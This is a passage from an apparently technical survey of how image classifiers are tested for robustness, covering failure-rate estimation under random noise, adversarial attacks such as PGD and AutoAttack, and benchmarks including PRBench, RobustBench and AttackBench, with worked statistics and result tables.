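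The definition is still in use, for example in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026). Webb and colleagues apply it with the own-answer oracle, while *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) uses the true label. The two versions agree whenever the classifier labels the seed image correctly.

F has no meaning until the tester states the input model. Suppose a classifier fails on a certain photograph whenever its brightness rises by more than 0.09, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its failure rate could be any of these:

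| Input model for the change in brightness | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Uniform between −0.1 and 0.1 | 5% |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.05 | 3.6% |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.1 | 18.4% |
| Uniform between −0.1 and 0 | 0% |

The effect is just as large on real networks. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a ResNet-18 network kept the correct label after random noise was added to small photographs. At a radius of 0.12, the network did so 47.07% of the time under uniform noise, 30.6% under Gaussian noise and 29.79% under Laplace noise, which has more very small and very large values.

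Changing the radius can reverse the ranking of two networks. Among the ordinarily trained networks, ViT-B scored slightly higher than the smaller ViT-S at a radius of 0.03 (98.92% against 98.83%) but clearly lower at 0.12 (81.72% against 85.92%).

When images have 150,528 numbers, drawing changes uniformly from an L2 ball produces almost only changes close to the maximum size. Half the volume of a ball in that many dimensions lies in the outermost 0.0005% of its radius, so a tester who draws uniformly from a ball of radius 2 will practically never test a change of size 1. To cover smaller changes, the tester has to draw the size of the change separately.

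### Plain sampling

In plain sampling, also called Monte Carlo sampling, the tester draws N images independently from the input model, runs the classifier on each and counts k failures. The estimate of F is k/N. Its standard error, the typical size of its random error, is

√( (k/N) × (1 − k/N) / N )

When k is large, the range within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate contains the true rate in about 95% of such experiments. With 150 failures in 5,000 tests, the estimate is 3%, the standard error is 0.24 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5% to 3.5%.

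The formula is unreliable when failures are rare. For 3 failures in 1,000 tests, it gives an interval from −0.04% to 0.64%, although a failure rate cannot be negative. The exact Clopper–Pearson method excludes a rate only if the probability of 3 or more failures, or of 3 or fewer, would be below 2.5% at that rate. This gives an interval from 0.06% to 0.87%.

With no failures at all, the simple formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the tester had proved the classifier perfect. The correct bound comes from asking how high the rate could be without making such a clean run implausible. If the true rate is F, the classifier passes N independent tests with probability (1 − F)^N. Setting this to 5% gives

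F = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

If a classifier passes all 3,000 randomly sampled tests, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.0998%, or about 0.1%. A classifier with a true rate of 0.1% would pass all 3,000 only about 5% of the time. Halving this bound takes twice as many tests, all passed. The 95% confidence no longer holds if the tester discards a run that contained a failure and starts again with fresh images.

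### Many copies of one photograph

The 3,000 tests have to be independent, and tests on perturbed copies of the same photograph usually are not. Suppose a tester makes 100 noisy copies of each of 30 photographs and the classifier gets all 3,000 right. The bound of 0.1% holds for the average failure rate on those 30 photographs, because the tester drew the noise independently. But a buyer wants to know the failure rate on other photographs, and the tester has sampled only 30. If the classifier failed on every noisy copy of 9.5% of all photographs, a random set of 30 would still include none of those photographs 5% of the time. The tester therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of 9.5% on new photographs.

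The same problem affects ordinary intervals. Suppose the 5,000 tests that produced 150 failures used 50 copies of each of 100 seed images. If the classifier failed on every copy of three seed images and on no copy of the other 97, the tester has effectively observed 3 failures in 100. The exact interval is then 0.6% to 8.5%, much wider than the 2.5% to 3.5% calculated from 5,000 tests.

Most cases lie between these extremes, with some seed images failing often and others occasionally. A tester can deal with them by resampling whole seed images, a version of the method called the bootstrap:

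1. Draw 100 seed images at random from the 100 in the suite, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all 50 results for each seed image drawn, and calculate the failure rate over the resulting 5,000 results.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the rates.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of them.

For the suite in which three seed images produce all 150 failures, the bootstrap gives an interval of roughly 0% to 7%. If the failures were spread evenly, with one or two per seed image, the interval would be very narrow. The bootstrap doesn't work for a suite without failures, because every resample has a failure rate of 0. The tester should then use the 3/N bound, where N is the number of seed images.

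Seed images may be related. Thirty frames from one video, for example, are nearly identical, so the tester should resample whole videos. To estimate the average failure rate with a fixed number of tests, it is better to use more seed images than more copies of each. Many copies are useful mainly for measuring the failure rate around one image.

### Multi-level splitting

Around a single seed image, failures can be so rare that plain sampling never finds one. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020) show in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* that the number of samples needed for a given relative accuracy grows in proportion to 1/F, where F is the true failure rate. A standard error of one tenth of F requires about 100/F samples. If F is 10^−12, that is 10^14 images, which would take a classifier that processes 1,000 images per second more than 3,000 years.

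Webb and colleagues instead adapt multi-level splitting, a method that Kahn and Harris introduced in 1951 to estimate the transmission of particles. It replaces one very rare event with a chain of fairly common ones. Images that almost fail are more common than images that fail, and the score s(x) shows how close each image is. The adaptive version works as follows:

1. Draw N images from the input model and calculate their scores.
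2. Set a threshold that only the top tenth of the scores reach.
3. Discard the other images, then copy the survivors at random until there are N images again.
4. Give each copy a small random change. Accept the change if the new image is still in the ball and still reaches the threshold, and otherwise undo it. Repeat this M times for each copy.
5. Calculate the new scores and return to step 2 with a higher threshold. When at least a tenth of the images score 0 or more, set the threshold to 0, record the share that reach it and stop.

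Without the random moves, the sample would soon consist of copies of a few images. The moves spread the copies over the whole region above the threshold. The acceptance rule in step 4 is correct if the input model is uniform. For other input models, the tester also has to accept moves towards less probable images less often, using the standard Metropolis–Hastings algorithm.

The estimate is the product of the shares. The probability of reaching the second threshold equals the probability of reaching the first, multiplied by the probability of reaching the second from there, and so on. With a true rate of 10^−12, a run might go like this:

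| Step | Threshold for the score | Share of images that reach it | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9.0 | 0.1 | 10^−1 |
| 2 | −7.8 | 0.1 | 10^−2 |
| 3 | −6.9 | 0.1 | 10^−3 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 11 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 10^−11 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.1 | 10^−12 |

The last share doesn't have to be one tenth. For example, a rate of 3 × 10^−5 takes four steps of 0.1 and a final one of 0.3. With N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, the 12 steps take about 120 million runs of the classifier, or a day and a half at 1,000 images per second. The method also gives the tester a collection of images that the classifier misclassifies.

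If the classifier never fails in the region, the thresholds approach 0 without reaching it, and the procedure would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore choose P_min, the smallest failure rate of interest. The running product can only decrease, so once it drops below P_min, the final estimate would also be below it. The program then stops and returns 0.

A region can contain failures even when the method returns 0. In one experiment on handwritten digits, P_min was e^−250, or about 10^−109. The L-infinity ball of radius 0.1 around a digit contains so many 8-bit images that, even at that rate, more than 10^1,000 of them could be failures. Random noise would practically never hit one, but an attacker might search for one. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be unsuitable when there is an effective adversary.

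### How well splitting worked

Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts from six numbers whether two cars will collide. Exact verification had already shown that the network violates 172 of 500 properties for some input and never violates the other 328. Splitting estimated a failure rate of 0 for all 328 and found violations of all 172. Plain sampling with 10^10 inputs missed the eight rarest violations and took about three minutes per property, while splitting typically took about three seconds.

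The next tests used classifiers for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, with uniform noise in L-infinity balls. Splitting and plain sampling agreed closely wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure. They also agreed for a network with about 2 million parameters that classifies photographs into 100 classes, where splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate and plain sampling took about an hour.

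The number of random moves, M, mattered more for larger images and rarer failures. On digits, M = 250 was acceptable and M = 1,000 was accurate, but CIFAR-10 images, which have about four times as many pixel values, needed more moves. Plain sampling finds none of the rarest failures, so comparing against it cannot reveal errors in their estimated rates.

Webb and colleagues also tracked a digit classifier's failure rate under random noise while they trained it to resist changes of up to 0.1 in any pixel. The rate fell at a radius of 0.2, but at 0.3 it began to rise again after about 20 rounds of training. Testing only at 0.1 would not have revealed this, since the classifier was already mostly robust at that radius before the training.

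### Later estimators and their errors

In *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021) ask the simpler question of whether the failure rate is below a limit the user sets. Their program keeps as few as two images. At each step it removes the image with the lowest score and replaces it with a randomly altered copy of another. The copy must score higher than the image it replaces. If no failure turns up within a set number of steps, the classifier passes.

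For a limit of 10^−10, the set number of steps is 64. A classifier whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would reach a failure after about 46 steps on average, and would complete all 64 without a failure in only about 1 run in 100. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of 1/limit, so lowering the limit from 10^−10 to 10^−30 raises the set number only to 167.

This reduced the computation enough to run the test on ImageNet photographs. With a limit of 10^−15 and uniform noise of up to 0.02 per number, ResNet50 passed on 81 of 100 correctly classified images and the smaller MobileNet on 71. Each image took an average of about 1,500 classifier runs. But the error guarantee assumes that each moved copy is independent of the image it came from, which is strictly true only after infinitely many moves. Tit and colleagues also tested networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, with a limit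 of 10^−50. Their test passed 9 of the 112 cases that an exact verification tool had rejected, which they attribute to the limit still being too high.

Too few random moves can produce a much worse error. In *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023) improved the moves by using the network's gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the score fastest. For one handwritten digit, the reference rate was 2.7 × 10^−16. The gradient method came close to this with about 10 moves per step. The splitting program of Webb and colleagues needed at least 500, and its estimates were far too low with fewer. For ResNet18 on an ImageNet photograph, splitting returned 0 even with large settings, although the reference rate was 1.1 × 10^−8.

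An estimate that is too low makes a classifier look safer than it is. The reference rates came from a long run of the gradient method itself, so they are not fully independent evidence. The ResNet18 result is still hard to dismiss, because the gradient method found actual failures where splitting reported none. A tester who gets an estimate of 0 should at least double the number of moves and run the program again. The gradient method needs access to the classifier's internals, so it cannot test a product that returns only labels.

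Importance sampling draws from a distribution in which failures are common, then weights the results to correct for this. Suppose the noise is a single number z from a standard normal distribution and the classifier fails when z is above 5, which has a probability of 2.9 × 10^−7. If the tester instead draws z from a normal distribution centred on 5 with the same variance, about half the tests fail. Each failure is weighted by the original density divided by the new one, e^(12.5 − 5z), and each pass counts as 0. The average over all tests estimates the original failure rate.

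The method gives a wrong estimate if the tester overlooks a group of failures. For example, if the classifier also fails when z is below −5, the true failure rate doubles, but draws centred on 5 will almost never land there. A draw that did would have a weight of around 10^16 and ruin the estimate. Bai and colleagues avoid this by searching systematically for the most probable point in every group of failures. Their guarantees cover Gaussian noise and networks built from piecewise linear functions. *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) uses adversarial attacks to find the failures. This works on digits and CIFAR-10, but it depends on the attack succeeding and cannot handle images as large as those in ImageNet.

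A score that measures closeness to failure poorly can also lead the search in the wrong direction. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns the score from examples of failures and non-failures. On handwritten digits, this reduced the average error by a factor of 400 to 500 compared with traditional splitting. However, the tester must already have some failures, which are hard to get when the failure rate is tiny. The method's statistical guarantee holds even if the user stops early, but it only limits how far the estimate can rise above the true rate. The estimate can still fall far below the true rate, which is the more dangerous error.

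Testers who want to rank classifiers often don't need these methods. Tit and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper that a few fragile images dominate the average failure rate over many seed images. If 990 of 1,000 seed images have a failure rate of 10^−9 and the other ten have a rate of 50%, the average is 0.5%, which plain sampling can easily measure.

### PRBench

Zhang and colleagues used plain sampling to build PRBench, the first benchmark dedicated to probabilistic robustness. It covers 229 trained models, 10 network designs and 7 sets of images, ranging from handwritten digits to a 50-class part of ImageNet. For each test image, PRBench draws 100 random perturbations from an L-infinity ball and records how often the classifier gives the correct label. It summarises the results with two scores:

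- PR is the average share of correct answers.
- ProbAcc is the share of images on which the classifier is right at least a set percentage of the time, such as 99%.

The two scores can differ widely. A classifier that is right 98% of the time on every image has a PR of 98%, but its ProbAcc at the 99% level is 0% because no image reaches 99%. A classifier that is always right on 98 images in 100 and always wrong on the rest gets 98% on both scores. ProbAcc suits a user who needs reliable answers on each image. Both scores leave out images that the classifier gets wrong without noise.

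The main comparison is between training methods. Ordinary training uses clean images. Noise training adds random noise to them. Adversarial training, in the common form called PGD, uses an attack to find a bad perturbation of each training image and teaches the classifier to label the result correctly. AT-PR is a variant that looks for the attacked image surrounded by the largest region of failures. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under uniform noise:

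| Training | Clean accuracy | PR, radius 0.03 | PR, radius 0.08 | PR, radius 0.12 | ProbAcc at 99%, radius 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 76.19% | 47.07% | 89.82% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 90.92% | 70.48% | 94.90% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 99.63% | 97.89% | 94.85% | 98.01% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 99.68% | 98.13% | 95.46% | 98.24% |

Ordinary and adversarial training differ by only two percentage points at a radius of 0.03, but by almost 48 points at 0.12. Adversarial training used a radius of about 0.03, so its benefit extended to changes much larger than those used in training. It even protected against random noise better than noise training, which is designed for that purpose. Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed only at probabilistic robustness. However, adversarial training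 lowers clean accuracy by 11 points, which many users would not accept if their cameras rarely produce noisy images.

The same table shows that random noise is a much easier test than a deliberate attack. The ordinarily trained network kept the right label 97.64% of the time under random noise at a radius of 0.03, but its accuracy was 0% against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, at about the same radius. Tit and colleagues cite a theoretical explanation for such gaps: to change the label, random noise typically has to be larger than an adversarial change by a factor of around the square root of the number of dimensions. For a full-size image, that factor is about 388.

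Small differences in the table mean little. At a radius of 0.03, AT-PR scores 0.05 points higher than PGD, but the standard error of PGD's score could be as large as 0.07 points, treating each test image as one observation. At the 99% level, ProbAcc's 100 draws are also too few to measure a failure rate near 1%. An image with a true failure rate of 2% should not count towards the score, but there is a 40% chance that it fails at most once in 100 draws and is counted anyway. With 1,000 draws, the chance of this error would be about 1%.

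PRBench also tests only one type of damage. Its noise changes every number independently, so a high score shows little about fog or a dirty lens, which change neighbouring pixels together.

### Operational profiles

Unlike these input models, an operational profile describes how people will use the classifier, by giving the frequency of each kind of input in service. A failure rate calculated with it therefore predicts the failure rate in use. Ballista's team rejected weighting inputs this way, but a tester who knows the application can do it.

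In practice the tester divides use into conditions. If condition j occurs with frequency w_j and the classifier fails at rate F_j in it, the overall rate is

F = w_1 × F_1 + w_2 × F_2 + …

For a roadside camera, the calculation might look like this:

| Condition | Share of use | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 80% | 1% | 0.80% |
| Rain | 12% | 4% | 0.48% |
| Night | 7% | 6% | 0.42% |
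| Fog | 1% | 30% | 0.30% |
| Total | 100% | | 2.00% |

Weighting the conditions equally would give a rate of 10.25%, about five times as high. The result is also sensitive to how often the rare conditions occur. If fog makes up 3% of use rather than 1%, and clear days make up 78%, the overall rate rises from 2% to 2.58%.

Rare conditions are the hardest to measure. A log of 10,000 images may contain 100 foggy ones, but if they all come from one morning, they cover only one instance of fog. Before a product goes on sale there may be no log, and a log from one city or season may not represent another. Someone also has to sort the images by condition. "Fog" covers everything from haze to near-zero visibility, so the tester also needs a distribution of fog densities. People may also change how they use a product once they trust it, for instance by driving in weather they used to avoid.

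Webb and colleagues note that the input model could also give more weight to more harmful failures. The result would then no longer be the probability of a failure, so it seems clearer to keep the frequencies in the profile and report the harm separately.

The tester can sample the conditions in different proportions from those in the profile. If 4,000 tests follow the profile, only about 40 are in fog, and the estimated failure rate in fog has a standard error of 7 percentage points. Running 1,000 tests in each condition instead reduces that error to 1.4 points and raises the standard error of the overall rate only slightly, from 0.22 to 0.27 points. Buyers can then put their own weights into the formula without running new tests.

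## Searching a region for the worst input

Random sampling estimates how often a classifier fails in a region, but it can miss failures that someone could find on purpose. The four-pixel image from the first section, (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90), is small enough to show why. Suppose a simple classifier calculates the score

s = 2a − b + c − 2d + 1

from the pixels a, b, c and d, and fails when s reaches 0. The seed image scores −0.20, so its label is correct. If a tester draws images uniformly from the L-infinity ball of radius 0.04, the classifier fails on only about one in 1,500. A tester who looks at the signs in the formula needs just one image. Raising a and c by 0.04 and lowering b and d by 0.04 adds 0.04 × (2 + 1 + 1 + 2) = 0.24 to the score, which brings it to 0.04.

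The gap widens with image size, because random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out while directed changes add up. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. If they all have equal weight in the score, the largest possible rise in the score is 96 times the standard deviation of the rise from uniform noise. A classifier could then pass billions of random tests and still fail after a directed change only a tenth as large as the radius allows. PRBench's ordinarily trained network shows such a gap, as it withstood small random noise but not attacks.

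### The worst-case test

In the worst-case test, a seed image fails if the classifier mislabels any image in the norm ball around it. Robust accuracy is the share of seed images that don't fail. The ball includes the seed image itself, so any seed image the classifier mislabels also fails, and robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that calculating robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known efficient method works in general. Testers instead search each ball with an attack, a program that looks for an image the classifier gets wrong. If the attack finds one, the seed image has definitely failed the test, but if it doesn't, a better attack still might.

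Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 seed images correctly, and an attack finds failures around 350 of those. The measured robust accuracy is 55%, but the true value could be anywhere from 0% to 55%, because the attack may have missed failures around the other 550. Every robust accuracy measured by an attack is therefore an upper bound, and a developer who tests with a weak attack gets a higher score. Only verification, which proves that a ball contains no failure, can give a lower bound.

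### Following the gradient

A real network has no short formula whose signs a tester can read off. Its gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the score, serves the same purpose. It is accurate only near the current image, so the attack has to move in small steps. The most popular method, projected gradient descent (PGD), works like this for an L-infinity ball:

1. Start at the seed image or at a random point in its ball.
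2. Calculate the gradient of the loss, a number that grows as the classifier gets closer to a mistake.
3. Move each number in the image up or down by a fixed step, whichever raises the loss.
4. Pull back any number that has left the ball or the range from 0 to 1.
5. Run the classifier on the new image. Stop if the label is wrong, and otherwise return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

If the radius is 8 and the step size is 3 on the 8-bit scale, a pixel that starts at 100 and increases at every step goes to 103, 106 and then 108, because 109 would be outside the ball.

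*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies two common reasons why PGD misses failures. One is its fixed step size, because the results depend heavily on the value and no single value suits every network. The other is the usual loss, cross-entropy, which is based on the probability the network assigns to the correct label. If the network is extremely confident, the computer rounds the gradient to 0, so the attack has no direction to follow.

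A network can look more robust to PGD with cross-entropy without being any more robust. Suppose a network with only two labels outputs 7.1 for "dog" and 4.6 for "wolf" on an image of a dog, giving "wolf" a probability of about 8%. Multiplying all the network's outputs by 100 never changes a label, but it lowers that probability to about 10^−109, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to 0. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then also 0, so PGD fails.

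### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's answer was AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings that testers don't have to tune for each classifier.

The first two attacks are versions of APGD, which is PGD with an automatic step size. The step size starts at twice the radius. With a budget of 100 steps, APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the moves since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled. After halving, it continues from the best image it has found. The search therefore explores the ball first and refines the result later.

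One version of APGD uses cross-entropy. The other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where logits are the network's raw outputs. For an image that the network still labels correctly,

DLR = −(correct output − highest wrong output) / (highest output − third-highest output)

With outputs of 7.1 for "dog", 4.6 for "wolf" and 2.1 for "cat", the DLR is −2.5/5.0 = −0.5. Multiplying the outputs by 100 gives −250/500, which is still −0.5, so a developer can't weaken this attack by rescaling the network. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets the nine wrong labels with the highest outputs, one at a time.

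The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, while APGD looks for the worst image within a given radius. The fourth, Square, doesn't use gradients, so it is useful against networks whose gradients are misleading or zero. It makes random changes to the image and keeps those that bring the classifier closer to a mistake, running the classifier up to 5,000 times per image.

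A seed image counts as a failure if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 networks, at a radius of about 8/255, show why one attack is not enough. The figures are robust accuracies in per cent, so a lower figure means a more effective attack.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Reported by developers |
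|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 | 68.7 |
| Neural level sets | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

On the level-sets network, changing APGD's loss from cross-entropy to DLR nearly halves the measured robust accuracy. On the k-winners-take-all network, FAB finds no failures beyond the errors the network already makes on clean images, while Square finds more failures than APGD does with either loss.

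Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic networks from published papers. For all but one, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the reported one, which came from an attack that used 180 restarts and required much more computation.

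Corrections this large change how networks rank. The network trained with adversarial interpolation was nearly 22 points more robust than the one trained with PGD according to the developers' own figures, but almost 8 points less robust under AutoAttack.

### RobustBench

RobustBench hosts public leaderboards and fixes most of the choices that could otherwise vary between testers. Its main leaderboards use an L-infinity radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet. Another uses an L2 radius of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. The organisers run AutoAttack on every network themselves. They keep separate leaderboards for common corruptions, where the score is the average accuracy over all corruptions and severities.

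Three eligibility rules exclude networks that AutoAttack can't test reliably:

- The network's gradients must not be zero in general. A network that first rounds each pixel to a few coarse levels breaks this rule, because a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output.
- The network must always give the same output for the same image. Randomness makes the gradients noisy, and an image may fail in one run and pass in the next.
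- The network must not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image, because calculating gradients through such a process is very difficult or expensive.

Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break these rules often make attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust. They accept that the rules may bias the leaderboard, but consider reliable scores more important than admitting every defence.

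AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even for an eligible network. The known example is the k-winners-take-all network. Square did much better on it than the gradient-based attacks, which are normally stronger. When the organisers ran Square from 30 random starting points instead of one, robust accuracy dropped from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks.

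In late 2020, the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 65.87% and a clean accuracy of 91.10%. A network with ordinary training scored 94.78% on clean images and 0.00% under attack. By March 2021, the record for robust accuracy was 66.56%. The best networks still used variants of PGD adversarial training, with additions such as extra training data or averaging the network's weights over the course of training.

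Croce and colleagues also used the collected networks to study side effects of this training. Most of the robust CIFAR-10 networks were underconfident, meaning that they were right more often than their predicted probabilities implied. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 21%, compared with 4% for an ordinary network. Robustness varied greatly between classes and was especially poor for deer.

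*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 RobustBench entries, the newest from 2024, with ordinary classifiers. MeanSparse, which filters small variations out of a network's internal signals after adversarial training, leads all four leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Entries | Leader's robust accuracy | Leader's clean accuracy | Best ordinary classifier, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
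| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

The CIFAR-10 record rose by about nine points between 2020 and 2024 but remains well below the 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated for people.

This robustness comes with lower accuracy on clean images. The CIFAR-10 leader mislabels 6.4% of them, about 13 times as many as the best ordinary classifier. Not all of this gap is due to adversarial training, since the best ordinary classifiers also have different designs. Bunzel compared the ImageNet entries with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design and found that the entries' clean accuracy was 8.5 percentage points lower on average. A buyer who expects few attacks may reasonably prefer a classifier ranked much lower on the leaderboard,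 or one that isn't on it.

### Testing the attacks themselves

A ranking based on attacks also depends on the quality of the attack software. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine networks, five for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. Every attack was limited to 2,000 operations per image, where an operation is one run of the classifier or one gradient calculation.

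AttackBench first records the smallest change with which each attack makes the classifier fail on each image. From these distances it draws a robustness curve, which shows robust accuracy at every radius. The curve starts at clean accuracy and falls as the radius grows, and a better attack makes it fall sooner. Nobody knows the true curve, so Cinà and colleagues approximate it by taking the smallest distance that any attack found for each image. An attack's optimality measures how close it comes to this combined result:

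optimality = (box − area under the attack's curve) / (box − area under the combined curve)

The box is the clean accuracy multiplied by the radius at which the combined curve reaches zero. In the following example, a classifier labels all four seed images correctly, and distances are in 8-bit steps.

| | Attack A | Attack B | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Image 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
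| Image 3 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Image 4 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Area under the curve up to 8 | 5.75 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Optimality | 75% | 83% | 100% |

The combined curve reaches zero at 8, so the box's area is 1 × 8 = 8. Attack A's optimality is (8 − 5.75)/(8 − 5) = 75%. An optimality of 100% means only that no other tested attack did better on any image, so a future attack could still find smaller changes.

The same attack can perform very differently in different software libraries. On CIFAR-10, APGD's original code had an optimality of 90.9% under the L1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values), while the ART library's version had 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to a single setting. ART started the attack from five random points instead of one, which used up the budget before the search could try smaller radii, so the gap might shrink with a larger budget. Under L-infinity,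 the distance used for most RobustBench scores, the gap was smaller but still large, at 97.5% against 77.5%.

An attack's original code isn't always its best implementation. For ImageNet networks under L-infinity, the original code reached only 39.1%, while the AdvLib library's version reached 97%. AdvLib used the DLR loss by default, while the original code used cross-entropy. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors that made some attacks crash.

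The targeted version of APGD, which AutoAttack includes, was the best L-infinity attack on both CIFAR-10 (97.6% optimality) and ImageNet (99.2%). No attack reached 100%, which supports AutoAttack's approach of combining several.

Testers can catch a badly broken attack by removing the limit on the radius. The attack can then turn the photograph into any image, so it should always make the classifier fail. One L-infinity attack in the Foolbox library succeeded on only 42.9% of CIFAR-10 images without a limit. A classifier that seems to withstand such an attack may not be robust.

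### One radius or a whole curve

Changing the radius can reverse a ranking, as it did for two PRBench networks under random noise. RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 leaderboard still tests only at a radius of 8/255. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) argues that results at one radius don't generalise to others and that a curve across radii gives a fuller picture.

The case for a fixed radius is that developers usually train a network to resist changes of a particular size, and RobustBench tests it at that size. The organisers also rely on radii that researchers chose to be small enough that the correct label should stay the same. The area under a curve is harder to interpret because it depends partly on clean accuracy, as Cinà and colleagues acknowledge, and can include radii so large that the label may no longer be correct.

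Testers can publish the curve and still rank classifiers at a radius they chose in advance. This needn't take much computation, because an attack that searches for the smallest change, such as FAB, gives a distance for every seed image, and testers can draw the curve from those distances.

### Fixed or tailored attacks

An expert designs an adaptive attack for a particular defence after studying how it works. Critics of fixed suites worry that developers will learn to defeat AutoAttack without making their classifiers robust. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), which combines a literature review with a testing tool, cites a newer attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. It also lists changes in leaderboard order under new attacks as a reason to doubt fixed suites.

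The RobustBench organisers reply that adaptive attacks are slow and cannot be standardised. Their quality also varies with the expert's skill, so a classifier may rank highly because its attacker was less capable. RobustBench treats the two approaches as complementary. It runs AutoAttack on every classifier, invites outsiders to submit stronger attacks, and shows the lowest known robust accuracy in a separate column. For the three leading CIFAR-10 networks in early 2021, an extra attack lowered the score by at most 0.06 points. The difference can be much larger for an unusual design, as it was for the k-winners-take-all network.

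Some newer defences fall outside the eligibility rules. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) built a CIFAR-10 classifier from artificial neurons that behave like coupled oscillators and start in random states. It reached a robust accuracy of 76.63% at 8/255 without adversarial training, higher than MeanSparse's 75.28%. Because the classifier is random, they had to test it with a version of AutoAttack that averages the gradient over 20 runs, and they warn against comparing the result directly with RobustBench scores. A ranking that includes both random and deterministic classifiers would need at least separate categories for them.

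### Unequal training

RobustBench standardises the test but not the training. The leading CIFAR-10 networks are large, and Habibi and colleagues report that developers have trained such networks on as many as 300 million different artificial images, compared with the 50,000 photographs in CIFAR-10's training set. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, argue that these differences make it impossible to tell whether a higher score comes from a better training method or from a bigger network and more data.

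Their benchmark compares more than 20 methods under equal conditions. For CIFAR-10, every method trains the same type of network, ResNet-18, for 100 passes through the same data, with no extra images. Each runs three times with different random seeds. The benchmark concentrates on fast adversarial training, which usually takes one gradient step to alter each training image, where PGD training takes several. These are some of the results for CIFAR-10:

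| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 117 minutes |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% | 49 minutes |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 43 minutes |
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 116 minutes |
| FGSM (basic single-step training) | 69.17% | 37.28% | 33 minutes |
| ELLE | 77.78% | 32.46% | 49 minutes |

The top three methods are within half a point of each other, although two of them take less than half as long as the first. Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but on CIFAR-10 these methods surpass it only if PGD runs without weight averaging. This comparison may be unfair, since Pan and Yao describe weight averaging as part of the standard setup for every method.

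The repeated runs also reveal unstable methods. ELLE's robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 points over its three runs, which suggests that training collapsed in one of them. A leaderboard that tests one trained network per method could reflect either a good run or a bad one.

Equal training conditions matter most to researchers who want to know which method works best. A buyer choosing between finished classifiers may not care whether a classifier's robustness comes from its training method or from 300 million extra images. RobustBench partly serves both groups by listing each network's design and whether it used extra data, so readers can compare similar entries.

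### Small changes, real conditions and many attacks

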